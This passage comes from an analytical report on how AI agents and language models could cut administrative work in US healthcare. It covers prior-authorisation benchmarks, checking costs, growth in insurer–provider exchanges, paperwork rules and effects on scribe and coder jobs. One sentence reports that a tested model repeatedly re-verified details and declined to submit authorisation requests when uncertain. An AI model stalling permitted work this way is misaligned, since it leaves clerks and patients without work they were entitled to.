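| 51.9% (best result in Anthropic's version, all tasks) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 13 | 8.5 |

The agent would have to succeed three times in four to halve the work and so meet the definition of exposure. This may be realistic for routine requests, as agents in HealthAdminBench passed 90 per cent when Bedi and colleagues wrote step-by-step instructions for each task. But writing such instructions for every insurer and service, and keeping them current, would take a lot of work.

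The estimate depends as much on the five minutes of checking as on the success rate. If checking took ten minutes, an agent that succeeded 51.9 per cent of the time would save almost nothing. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because a failed attempt often contains useful work. GPT-5.4 got more than four-fifths of the individual steps right in HealthAdminBench, so a clerk might only have to attach a missing file. But some failures take more than 20 minutes to fix, especially if the agent has already sent the wrong form. Model fees matter little by comparison. GPT-5.5, the best agent at the provider's requests in χ-Bench, cost about $1.29 per task.

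Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with parts of their handbook removed and found that more instructions did not always help. On authorisation requests, the model did slightly better with both the medical and the procedural parts removed than with only one removed. With one part left, it kept verifying details and declined to submit when it was uncertain. On the insurer's reviews, removing the procedural part cut its success rate from 32.0 to 17.3 per cent.

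### Cheaper exchanges, and more of them

Both calculations hold the amount of work fixed, but insurers and healthcare providers often create work for each other. When an insurer asks a question, a provider's clerk has to search the record and a reviewer then has to read the answer. PHTI found that AI may lower the cost of authorisation for a single organisation but has not lowered it for the whole system.

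CAQH's figures show something similar with older technology. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions of its Index, the average cost of a medical exchange fell by 27 per cent, from about $1.50 to $1.09. Total spending fell by only 9 per cent, from $82.7 billion to $75.3 billion, because the number of exchanges grew by a quarter. If the number had stayed the same, spending would have fallen to about $60 billion, so the extra exchanges offset two-thirds of the saving. Some of these were probably useful, such as checks of a patient's insurance cover before a visit instead of after it. The mix of exchanges may also have changed, and a cyberattack disrupted the last year. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt forecasts that multiply today's volume by a lower cost per exchange.

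Automation can also mean that work people now leave undone gets done. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act as a patient's advocate. In one case, a patient with both Medicare and Medicaid needs a new walker. The agent has to find out which programme pays, get a prescription and place the order, and it must get the patient's permission before acting. It fails if it doesn't get the walker or gets it through an invalid route. None of the national estimates includes the hours that patients and relatives spend on such tasks.

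People in households with incomes below $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial. If free software wrote their appeals, insurers would have more letters to answer, and some of these patients would get care that they now go without. A measure of administrative hours would include the time spent on the extra letters but not the benefit to these patients.

### Abolishing the task

Exposure scores are based on a fixed list of tasks, but insurers and governments require much of the paperwork in medicine and can reduce it. Since January 2021, billing rules for office visits have not used the amount of history and examination recorded to set the bill, so a scribe that fills in those details faster is less useful than it would have been under the old rules.

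PHTI puts the paperwork for prior authorisation at $60 to $80 a round and the initial denial rate at one request in ten, which comes to $600 to $800 of paperwork for every initial denial. That is little if the denial prevents an unnecessary $17,000 implant, but it may be more than the insurer saves by refusing a cheap scan, particularly if it later approves the scan on appeal. The requirement also deters some doctors from ordering a service at all. This contributes to the saving of up to 5 per cent of medical and drug spending that PHTI cites, and an insurer that dropped the requirement would lose the deterrent effect.

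Participants in PHTI's workshop suggested two replacements for prior authorisation. One is to review treatment after it happens but before paying for it, which removes the wait but leaves the provider at risk of not being paid. The other is to let providers skip the review in return for a lower rate. A practice that spends $20 to $30 on each request should accept a discount of about that much, which on a $300 scan would be 7 to 10 per cent. It might accept a larger discount to spare its patients the delay. Doctors who order many unnecessary scans would also take the discount, so the insurer would still have to watch for unusual ordering. Both ideas would require insurers to change how they do business, whereas a practice can buy an AI agent on its own.

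### Jobs so far

The clearest observed effect on jobs is among human scribes. UW Health saved $4.4 million by replacing most of its remote scribes with Abridge, or about $20,000 for each clinician who gave one up. That is well below a full-time American salary, so many of the scribes probably worked part time, served several clinicians or were based abroad. The number of clinicians who gave up a scribe is therefore a poor guide to the number of people who lost work.

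There is less evidence on coders. The trials of suggested codes in Scandinavia and Taiwan measured time but not employment. If a department spent half its hours on longer notes and cut the time for those by 46 per cent, as in the Scandinavian trial, it would need 23 per cent fewer hours for the same work. Managers could respond by cutting jobs, leaving vacancies unfilled or clearing a backlog, and the trial can't show which they would choose. GAO thinks the newer tools could replace coders but gives no count of jobs lost.

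A fall in the national number of coding and billing clerks would not by itself show that language models had replaced them, because outsourcing, older software and the growth in claims were already changing those departments. Researchers would need to compare hospitals that adopted a tool with similar ones that did not, as the better studies of scribes have done when measuring time.

Some hospitals have added staff because of AI-assisted review, as those dealing with Virtix Health in Washington reported.
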